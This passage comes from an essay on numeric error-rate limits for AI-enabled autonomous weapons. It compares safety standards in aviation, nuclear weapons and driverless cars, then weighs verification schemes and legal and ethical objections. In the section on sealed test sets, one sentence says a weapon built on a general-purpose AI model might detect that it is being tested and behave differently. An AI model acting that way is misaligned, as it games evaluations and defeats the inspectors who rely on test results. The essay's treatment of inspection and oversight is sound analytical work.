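AI could also have contributed without making an error itself. The Washington Institute quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, as saying that AI had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. If a staff approves 50 targets a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, it makes one mistake every four days on average. If software lets them approve 1,000 a day at the same error rate, they make five a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, which suggests the error rate might rise too.

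The simplest way to avoid arguing over blame is to count every attack on a site that wasn't a lawful target, whatever the cause. Minab would then count as one failure. But this rate would reflect the data, the software and the staff together, so it couldn't show whether AI had made such attacks more or less common. That would require a comparison with similar staff working without AI, and armies have made serious targeting mistakes without it. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 passengers, and that investigators blamed human error.

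Dividing one school by 13,000 targets gives an error rate of about 0.008 percent, but this is a minimum. The UN mission also concluded that American forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack on a sports center in Lamerd, which the United States denies striking. The White House described all the targets as legitimate, while journalists reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The rate would exceed 1 percent if more than 130 targets were wrong, but nobody has published a count that could confirm or exclude this.

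The error rate also depends on the period chosen. The Minab and Lamerd strikes both happened on the first day, when American forces hit about 1,000 targets. Those two strikes alone would make the first day's error rate at least 0.2 percent, some 13 times the minimum for the whole campaign. The crowded opening hours may have been more dangerous for civilians, or the UN mission may have examined that period more closely.

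### Hit rates for drones in Ukraine

The most specific public figures for AI-guided drones in Ukraine are hit rates. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington research center CSIS, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a pilot and a small attack drone as it nears the target. With autonomous navigation, the pilot can choose a target and let the software steer the drone the rest of the way.

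At the lower rates, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at the higher rates it needs fewer than two. An improvement that large would explain why Ukrainian units want the software. But Bondar's figures come without a published count of flights or a breakdown by weather, type of target or strength of jamming. Units may also have given the new drones to their best pilots.

A hit rate also can't replace the error rate that a threshold would need. A drone that loses its target and crashes in an empty field lowers the hit rate but harms nobody. If the pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the software follows it perfectly, the flight may be recorded as a hit. To measure wrong-target errors, someone would have to find out what each drone struck, including the 20 to 30 percent that didn't hit what the pilot had chosen.

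### Finding a fault without knowing the rate

Combat can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. A recognition test on current, well-labeled images wouldn't have revealed that a database still listed a school as part of a naval base, or that officers in a hurry would ignore a warning. Patriot's automatic procedures worked against the missiles it was built to stop, and the danger became obvious only when crews used them in a sky full of friendly aircraft. One confirmed case justifies repairing such a fault, even if nobody knows how often it occurs.

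Calculating an error rate requires information about the attacks that went right as well as those that went wrong. Journalists and UN investigators usually examine strikes that killed many people, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never attract attention. The list of bomblet sites in southern Lebanon was similarly selective, because sites were listed when someone had found duds there.

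Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who also briefed the Patriot task force in 2003, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If investigators checked 299 of the 13,000 targets in Iran, chosen at random, and found that every one had been lawful, they could claim an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. They would need the full list of strikes, the intelligence behind each one and access to the sites, many of them inside Iranian military bases.

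## How numeric safety limits are enforced, and what checking an AI weapon would take

The American military holds the list of its strikes in Iran and the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can't calculate its error rate. In civil aviation, a manufacturer has to show regulators the equivalent evidence before selling an airliner. Airliners, nuclear weapons and driverless cars are the best case for safety figures, because in each field someone collects the evidence and can act on it.

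### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies possible failures of an airliner's systems by the harm they would do. A failure is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the plane. The probability of such a failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, according to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance for companies seeking approval of a design. For a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour.

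British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the plane's systems. This left one in 10 million hours for all system failures. They then assumed that a plane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. They chose 100 for convenience, because adding up every hazard was impractical. But the calculation started from a risk that passengers already accepted, whereas the Pentagon's 1 percent limit for bomblets has no known derivation.

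No test can show that a plane meets this limit. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the formula used for bomblets, or 342 years for 1,000 planes flying day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to fail once. They also considered predicting a program's reliability from the bugs engineers had already found and fixed. For one experimental program, they calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years.

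The FAA therefore relies on analysis of the design. Suppose a flight control has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. Engineers can show each channel's rate with about 300,000 hours of testing, spread across many copies running at once. The calculation only works if the channels fail independently, so manufacturers must also look for causes that could disable both, such as damage to equipment installed close together.

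Hidden failures can also make the calculation wrong. If the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed reaches about 1 percent just before each inspection. The probability of losing both channels in the next hour is then one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit.

The FAA requires more than a calculated failure rate below the limit. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. And a manufacturer can't use an average to hide a higher risk in some conditions. If it designs a plane to fly in cloud, its analysis must normally assume that the plane is in cloud. Under that rule, a bomblet meant for use in mud would have to meet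 its failure-rate limit in mud.

The FAA's numeric limits don't cover design mistakes in software, because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Manufacturers instead follow a prescribed development process, which is stricter when an error could do more harm. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on flight crews' mistakes, and its definition of outside events excludes sabotage. An army that copied the FAA's method for an AI weapon would therefore have no number for faulty recognition software, careless operators or enemy deception.

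Regulators learn from accidents where the analysis was wrong. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule, tightened the treatment of hidden failures after accidents and incidents in service. Earlier rules had allowed a plane to fly with a hidden fault that could cause a catastrophe if one more failure occurred. The new rule also responds to recommendations on flight controls that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates crashes, made in 1999, so even in aviation, acting on accident data took 25 years.

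### One in a million, given an accident

An American nuclear weapon has two limits on accidental detonation. In normal storage, the chance must not exceed one in a billion. In an "abnormal environment", such as a fire or plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million, as the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek explained in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*

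The Pentagon official Carl Walske issued these limits in 1968, when the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. The one-in-a-billion limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 30,000 would detonate in normal conditions was about one in 33,000. If the limit had applied to each year instead, and each weapon had lasted 30 years, the chance would have been about one in 1,100.

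Showing by testing that weapons meet the one-in-a-million limit would require crashing or burning about 3 million of them. The historical record includes too few accidents to show it either. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports many accidents and close calls but no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. Even 100 accidents without a detonation would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a detonation per accident is below about 3 percent.

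Weapon designers, like aircraft makers, therefore combine several safeguards that they can test separately. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators and lets power through only after a coded signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Designers also make sure that, in a fire, a part the weapon needs to detonate fails before the barrier does. They learned from past accidents to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray current can all strike the same weapon, in the worst possible order. Early estimates of the risk included random component failures but left out human error, which was probably the greater danger.

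According to a US Department of Defense (DoD) safety manual, DoD sets numeric criteria for each weapon. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design the warheads, applies these criteria with a group of project officers. Under the same manual, safety groups check that design features and handling procedures meet DoD's four safety standards.

All of these people answer to the government that owns the weapons, and outsiders can't see most of their evidence. The arrangement is still fairly credible because an accidental detonation would probably happen on American or allied soil, so the government has a strong reason to look for faults. An army has less reason to look for errors that kill foreign civilians.

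### Driverless cars against human drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent rarer, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

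Waymo uses a separate internal review to decide whether new software is safe enough, then uses the crash data as a check. This comparison isn't a legal limit, but it shows how much work it takes to compare two error rates fairly.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its figure for human drivers comes from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raised it on the estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 percent. Waymo also left freeways out of the human figure and weighted it by the districts where its cars drive. The adjusted human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets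 much snow.

Comparing crash rates can mislead if they count different things. American drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the human rate of 1.9 would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

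Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked the comparison differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read the written accounts of driverless car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They began with 1,692 records, removed duplicates and incidents such as a parking gate striking a car, and judged 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in its first 50 million or so driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. However, the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate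 was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable because people have to read every crash account, and crashes will increase as fleets grow. A bigger problem is that companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard of measurement because its data are inconsistent.

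Critics also object that Waymo produced much of the evidence. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research and that the cars drove mostly in cities, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways. Waymo answered that journals peer-reviewed the papers and that researchers can get the raw data. The highway objection is weak against the 82 percent figure, because the human rate used in that comparison excludes freeways, but it's a good reason not to apply the figure to freeway driving.

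Another dispute is over which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim about serious crashes is wrong. Waymo acknowledges that no public data would support a broad comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

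There is even less evidence on deaths. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo has since driven much farther, but its headline comparison still groups deaths with serious injuries.

### Access, incidents, stable designs and declared conditions

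These limits can be enforced because someone with power over the product can see how it performs. The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner, NHTSA can investigate a company's crash reports, and the Pentagon's safety groups can examine a warhead's design. Companies also have to report failures, but they must report crashes and not miles driven, so the reports alone can't establish a crash rate.

The operating conditions are written down too. An airliner's flight manual sets the conditions in which it may fly, the nuclear limits distinguish normal from abnormal environments, and Waymo's cars drive themselves only in approved areas. Aircraft designs also stay stable enough for evidence to accumulate. When a manufacturer modifies a certified plane, it must at least assess whether the old safety analysis still holds. Driverless cars are the weakest example of this stability. Waymo's 271 million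 miles cover years of changing software, so its newest version may be better or worse than the average.

The US military already has reviewers with access to its weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes a joint safety review of any munition that one service might use in operations with the others, and a legal review of each weapon. Hall, then an analyst for the Joint Staff, thought this process would suit autonomous weapons with minor changes, but he also wrote that it was becoming harder to predict their performance against an adaptive enemy. The reviewers also belong to the organization that wants the weapon. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, suggests adding outside audits, certification and compulsory reporting.

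### A specimen clause

Suppose a treaty or national law set this limit for an autonomous weapon: in declared conditions, no more than one attack in 1,000 may hit a protected person or object, and this must be shown with 95 percent confidence. Protected people include civilians and surrendering soldiers, and protected objects include hospitals and homes. American forces reportedly hit 13,000 targets in Iran. In a campaign with that many attacks, the limit would allow 13 errors.

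The word "hit" is too broad if the limit is meant to cover only mistakes in choosing targets. It would also count bystanders injured in a strike on a lawful target, although the law of war sometimes permits that harm. It would be better to count attacks *aimed* at a protected person or object.

The declared conditions must also include the number of civilians nearby, because a larger share of the same software's choices will be wrong where lawful targets are rarer. A state could meet the clause by declaring an empty desert as the place of use and then use the weapon in a town.

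Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the limit takes 2,995 independent trials without an error. That is feasible, unlike 3 billion flight hours. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), the software engineer Martyn Thomas points out that showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours with 99 percent confidence takes only about 200 days of testing, provided that the test resembles real use closely enough and testers notice every failure. Both conditions are hard to satisfy for an autonomous weapon.

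The 2,995 trials also cover just one set of conditions. A state might declare twelve, covering open country, towns and forest, each by day and by night, with and without jamming. Testing all twelve would take 35,940 trials, or almost a year at 100 a day. If the software changed every month and each version needed a full test, the total would be about 431,000 trials a year, or nearly 1,200 a day.

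As with bomblets, a test that allows no errors would reject many weapons that comply. The table gives the chance of passing for weapons with different true error rates, assuming each weapon's rate is the same in every condition.

| True error rate | One condition | All twelve | All twelve, every month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 3% | Almost none |
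| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.7% | 96% | 65% |

A weapon ten times better than the clause requires would therefore fail the full test 97 percent of the time. Inspectors could instead run 7,752 trials in each condition and allow up to three errors. The same weapon would then pass all twelve conditions about 91 percent of the time, but each version of the weapon would need about 93,000 trials in total.

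Inspectors could combine several ways of checking such a limit, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Sealed test sets

Only computers could run this many trials. An inspection body could prepare recorded or simulated scenes, keep them secret, and run the weapon's software on them inside a sealed facility. It would need to release only the error counts.

The state would still have to reveal a lot. Inspectors would need to know what the weapon's cameras and radar can detect in order to make realistic scenes, and they would need the software to run the test. The results are also sensitive, because an enemy could exploit a high error rate in forests at night. Publishing only a pass or fail would reduce that risk.

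The simplest way to cheat would be to submit one version of the software and field another. Inspectors could guard against this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters even one bit of it. They would record the hash of the version that passed and compare it with the hash of the software in weapons picked at random from storage. The hash would also have to cover the settings, including the cut-off for attacking.

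A state could also obtain the scenes and train its software on them. Even without a leak, developers would learn something about a fixed set of scenes from repeated scores. Monthly testing would therefore need a steady supply of new scenes, each with a reliable answer about who was a lawful target. A weapon that used a general-purpose AI model might also detect that it was being tested and behave differently.

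Retesting creates a subtler problem, because some new versions will pass by luck. When safety-critical software fails a test of this kind, its makers normally have to remove the fault and test again, and Littlewood and Wright studied how long the new test should be. Suppose a weapon is exactly at the limit in one condition and makes no errors in the others. It has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so a maker who keeps submitting slightly altered versions has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Inspectors should therefore count failed attempts and require a longer test after each one.

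### Witnessed trials

Inspectors could also watch the weapon fly against dummy targets and stand-ins for civilians. They couldn't watch enough flights to show compliance with the clause, but they could check whether the simulation was realistic. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, three or more errors in 300 flights would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time, so three errors would be strong evidence that the simulation had left something out.

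Witnesses would learn the weapon's range, speed, search pattern and reaction to jamming. A state might refuse to let rivals' experts watch but accept inspectors from neutral countries.

The owner could cheat in a trial by choosing easy ground, which can make a weapon look more reliable than it is even in an honest trial like Norway's. The owner could also prepare a few flawless weapons for the trial or have a hidden operator steer them. To prevent this, inspectors should pick the weapons from ordinary stock, arrange the test scene on the day and monitor radio signals. Even with these measures, the trial would not show how the weapon copes with an enemy who has spent months studying it.

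### Tamper-proof logs

Logs could provide the total number of attacks, which investigators usually lack. The most detailed proposal for treaty inspectors to use them comes from Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive systems, while allowing remotely controlled ones. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no hidden autonomous mode, so they proposed checking afterward that a person had ordered each attack.

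In one proposed scheme, the operator's console saves a record of every attack, which could include the images on the screen, video of the operator's hands and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command. A second box on the weapon logs when it fires, so inspectors can check that the command came first. The treaty organization regularly visits to inspect the boxes and collect the hashes. If a suspicious attack leads to an inquiry, the state produces the record, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed it.

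Gubrud and Altmann designed this scheme to verify human control, but inspectors could adapt it to measure errors. If each box numbered its entries, the treaty organization would know how many attacks the weapons had made and would notice any gaps. It could then choose entries at random and ask the state to open those records. If it checked 2,995 records and found no errors, the weapon would meet the specimen clause. A missing record would have to count as an error, because otherwise a state could hide errors by losing the records that showed them.

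A stolen hash database would show an enemy how often an army attacks and when, because times are stored with the hashes. A 2013 paper was therefore too optimistic in saying the enemy would get only "strings of gibberish". Collecting the hashes weeks later would make the timing information less useful to the enemy. Opening full records would expose more, including what the sensors can see and which targets the army was hunting.

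A hash can prove that nobody changed a record after the box sealed it, but the record may already have been false. A state could feed the box fake images or use weapons it never registered. Even an accurate record might not show whether the target was lawful.

The proposal doesn't address how to preserve the records of weapons that destroy themselves, as many current ones do. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys its own box, so it would have to transmit the record first. But armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the radio link. The record may therefore be least likely to survive under jamming, where autonomy is most useful. Drones would have the same problem with the records that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would require.

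### Investigation after strikes

Someone still has to find out who or what the weapon hit. Investigators can compare the log with debris, satellite images, hospital records and witnesses' accounts.

Investigators need much less evidence to show a violation than to show compliance. A weapon that makes 13,000 attacks at exactly the permitted error rate has only about a 4 percent chance of producing 20 or more errors. Twenty confirmed errors would be good evidence that the weapon exceeds the limit, even if nobody examined the other 12,980 attacks. To show compliance, investigators would have to visit 2,995 sites chosen at random and find no errors, which is hardly possible in a war. A treaty could use complaints from the field to catch violations and rely on tests and logs for the rest.

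To justify an attack, a state may have to reveal an informant, an intercepted call or the reason it was watching a building. The attacking state could cheat by refusing access, clearing away debris, blaming the other side or claiming that the dead were fighters. The state under attack can also cheat, by removing weapons and uniforms before investigators arrive. Investigators who reach the site quickly and hold a sealed record of the attack would have a better chance of detecting cheating by either side.

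### Retesting after updates

Fully testing every update is probably unworkable during a war, when an enemy may change its camouflage faster than inspectors can run 35,940 trials. Thomas would let developers skip retesting only if they can formally show that a change won't affect reliability. Engineers could make such changes easier to identify by keeping the target-selection software separate from navigation and communications. Updates to navigation or communications might then need only a short check.

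For changes to target selection, inspectors could run the old and new versions on the same stored scenes and examine only those where the decisions differ. They wouldn't need to know the right answer in every scene, so they could use large amounts of ordinary combat footage. If the two versions agreed in all of 2,995 independent scenes, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that they differ in fewer than one in 1,000. The new version's error rate could still be higher than the old one's by up to one in 1,000. A weapon that had only just passed would therefore need a full test, while one with an error rate far below the limit could go through several small updates before needing one.

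Inspectors would learn from retesting what the army had changed, and often which enemy trick had prompted the change. A state could evade retesting by calling a major change minor, moving the change into a data file or letting weapons learn in the field. Random checks of the software's hash would expose unreported changes, provided the checks covered data files and settings. Weapons that keep learning after the test could not meet a retesting rule, because their software would no longer match the version that passed.

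### Who could do the checking

Inspectors from the country that owns the weapon could have security clearances and see everything, as in the American nuclear program. But other states would trust their approval less than an international body's, especially if officials classified the testing methods, as the White House's June 2026 order allows. An international body would need access to secrets that few armies would share.

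National inspectors could run the sealed tests and retests, and a treaty organization could hold the hashes, witness a few trials and investigate suspicious strikes. The organization would then have independent evidence if a weapon passed its national tests but kept hitting civilians.

It would also need the power to act on that evidence. The specimen clause sets a limit but no consequence for exceeding it. The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner, and the manufacturer then loses sales. An army ordered to withdraw a weapon in the middle of a war could lose ground or soldiers' lives, so it would have a much stronger reason to hide errors or demand a waiver.

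## Legal and ethical arguments over a number for autonomous weapons

Governments would have to agree that a number is the right kind of rule for autonomous weapons before inspectors could enforce a failure-rate threshold. Some writers and governments think it is not, and those who favor some measure of error disagree about what to compare it with. Better testing would settle part of the disagreement, but the rest is about which risks an army may impose on people.

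### Better than which soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed comparing an autonomous weapon with the soldiers it would replace. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he accepted that no machine would behave perfectly in war but thought machines could eventually follow the law of war better than people do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, and it doesn't panic or take revenge. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman later made a related argument that banning autonomous weapons could cost civilian lives if the weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than troops.

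Arkin's benchmark is easier to justify than the 1 percent limit for bomblets, because a weapon that errs less than the alternative saves lives. But nobody has measured the human error rate. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq admitted mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. That figure is a share of troops rather than decisions, and it concerns abuse more than mistaken targets. It supports Arkin's view that soldiers often behave badly, but it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a weapon's.

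The answer would also depend on the soldiers and the task. A weapon might make fewer mistakes than a frightened conscript at a checkpoint at night, but more than a trained observer who has watched the same house for a week. In the Army exercises that Bloomberg reported, soldiers recognized tanks more often than the Maven software did, but Maven was faster. An army that wanted to field a weapon could choose the comparison that made it look best, just as the safety record of driverless cars looks better or worse depending on which human drivers they are compared with.

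Even with the soldiers and the task fixed, the comparison would take a large trial. Suppose soldiers choose a wrong target in 1 percent of decisions and the software does so in 0.5 percent. Testers would need about 3,700 decisions from the soldiers and as many from the software to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the software is better. Soldiers in a simulator also know that nobody will shoot them, so they would probably feel less of the fear and anger central to Arkin's argument and perform better than they do in combat.

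The best objection to Arkin is legal. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires more than outperforming an average soldier. If an officer has time to review the software's choices and would catch half of its mistakes, the army can't skip the review just because the software makes fewer mistakes than an average soldier. Arkin's supporters can reply that sometimes an officer has no time, as when a missile is approaching a ship. The fair comparison would then be with the best alternative the army could use at that moment. This is a better benchmark than the average soldier, though it would change whenever armies improved their tools.

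Arkin's benchmark also does not account for the number of attacks. A weapon with a lower error rate than soldiers can still make more mistakes in total if it lets an army attack far more often.

### A matrix of likelihood and severity

In their paper on risk-based regulation, Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and Taddeo argue that governments and other affected groups should agree on how much risk to tolerate. They adapt a framework that the UN's climate panel uses. They consider the hazard (such as how much the weapon decides by itself and how large its warhead is), who and what is within its reach, how vulnerable those people are, and what safeguards exist. Someone who depends on a medical device, or who is too poor to leave a battle zone, is more vulnerable than a neighbor the same distance from the target.

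They then place each weapon in a matrix, shown here with their example ratings. Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

| Severity of harm | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
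| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The underlying framework is qualitative, but Blanchard and colleagues call the whole method semi-quantitative because it expresses likelihoods in numbers and harms in words. Including severity improves on a dud rate, which is the same whether the failures happen in a desert or a playground. But the columns are far too wide for the errors that matter here. One wrong attack in 1,000 and one in six both belong in the first column, where the risk of even major harm is "low". For serious harm, the risk rating jumps from negligible to high as the likelihood crosses 0.2.

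The matrix also does not specify whether likelihood means the chance of an error in a single attack or over a whole campaign. A weapon that wrongly attacks a protected person or object once in 1,000 attacks belongs in the first column for a single attack. Over a campaign of 13,000 attacks, at least one such error is almost certain, so the same weapon moves to the last column and its rating for major harm changes from low to extreme.

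Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point and suggest refinements, such as a continuous scale with bands for uncertainty. They would also adjust the likelihood for the quality of the evidence, so that a low estimate with weak support could count the same as a higher one with strong support. A confidence level similarly accounts for the strength of the evidence from tests. Their adjustment can also include evidence that can't be put into a formula, such as experts' doubts about a simulation, but it relies on judgment, so two regulators could rate the same weapon differently.

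The rating doesn't decide whether a risk is acceptable. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to "risk appetite", meaning how much risk a community is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × w₁) / (C × w₂)

In the formula, I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important the weapon is for a competing aim such as national security. The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much the community values the principle and the aim in the abstract. A high W favors protecting the principle. Suppose the weights are equal, the interference is 4 and the military importance is 2. W is then 2, which favors protecting civilians. If the army starts losing the war and raises the importance to 16, W falls to 0.25, though the weapon is no more accurate.

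Blanchard and colleagues put no values into the formula, because states have no agreed view of the risks and any figures could look arbitrary. The example also shows that the result depends heavily on who fills in the values. Blanchard and colleagues want armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organizations to deliberate together on behalf of the international community, but they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to that community. Unlike airline passengers, people living under an enemy's drones don't choose the risk or share in the benefit, and a worldwide forum could outvote them.

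One argument for the proposal is that armies already weigh military gain against civilian risk, usually in private and without asking anyone who might be hit. A forum would at least let others see and dispute the values.

### Thresholds for each place and crew

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Nathan Wood argues against a single reliability score because reliability depends on the user as well as the setting. A sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable that was reliable an hour earlier. Predictability depends on who is making the prediction, just as a dog's owner can foresee what it will do when a stranger can't. An autonomous weapon's performance also depends on the skill of the people who maintain its hardware, fix its software and load it.

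Wood concludes that one can't directly compare a machine's reliability with a human's. The useful comparison is between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use conventional ones. This comparison improves on Arkin's benchmark because it includes the crew's mistakes as well as the software's.

Setting a separate threshold for each set of conditions would answer much of this objection. Testing a weapon against the specimen clause in twelve conditions took 35,940 error-free trials, and repeating those tests at three levels of crew training would triple that to 107,820. Regulators could reduce the number of trials by testing crews separately from weapons, as aviation authorities license pilots separately from aircraft. The rule could also forbid use in any condition that the owner had not declared and tested, which would prevent use in the sandstorm if the crew or the weapon detected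 it in time.

Part of Wood's objection still holds, because nobody could run thousands of trials with each crew. A threshold would have to cover a class of crews, and a commander would still have to judge whether a tired crew belongs in it. Wood would leave more to that judgment, but his approach offers no point at which an outsider could say that a weapon had failed. A maker could blame every bad result on the user or the weather, as some manufacturers and governments did when bomblets that had passed their tests failed in war.

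### Uses that no error rate would justify

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in a joint appeal in August 2026 (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). An ICRC expert said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

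One objection to the moral view is that artillery shells and landmines are also incapable of respecting human dignity, and that a civilian gains nothing from being killed by a human's mistake instead of a machine's. If the machine made fewer mistakes, more people would die under the prohibition. Someone who holds the moral view can accept those deaths, as many people reject torture even when it might save lives, so no error rate could settle the disagreement.

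The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also makes a practical argument that depends less on moral intuition. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded, sick or surrendering. It proposes banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with weapons whose target profile represents a person. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

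As a counterexample to the ICRC's clause, Wood describes an army sending an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, with strict limits on area and time. The clause would forbid this, but Wood suggests it would arguably be permissible, comparing it to shelling the trench, which requires no new judgment about each soldier once the guns are firing. The example is strong if the trench contains only soldiers who are still fighting. But a weapon that searches the trench will encounter wounded and surrendering soldiers at close range, where a human attacker could often recognize them and would have to spare them.

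The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use. A tank's status rarely changes, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes.

This restriction would lower the share of wrong attacks even if the software did not improve, because a smaller share of its flags are wrong where lawful targets are common, such as in an area where nearly all the large vehicles are tanks. An inspector could also check the target list and the map without estimating an error rate, just as anyone can count the bomblets in a shell.

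But armies fighting insurgents face many pickup trucks and few tanks, so the restriction would leave them little use for these weapons. The ICRC would probably regard that as the purpose of the restriction. The restriction can't ensure that the software recognizes a tank or ignores a tractor that looks like one. The ICRC therefore supports requirements for reliability and testing as well, so its position is compatible with a numeric limit on the weapons that remain lawful.

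Stop Killer Robots also bases its demand on bias. If the error rate were 5 percent for a tenth of the population and about 0.56 percent for everyone else, the average could still be 1 percent. That tenth might be people whose clothing or skin color was rare in the training data. At the September 2026 talks, the campaign argued that the response to such discrimination must include a ban on weapons that target people, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A regulator could instead set a threshold for each group, but someone would have to decide which groups to test, and any group they overlooked would have no protection.

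### Existing law and national review

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, bdnews24 (2026) reported from Reuters in March. But their statements to the CCW experts in September show that they object to different things.

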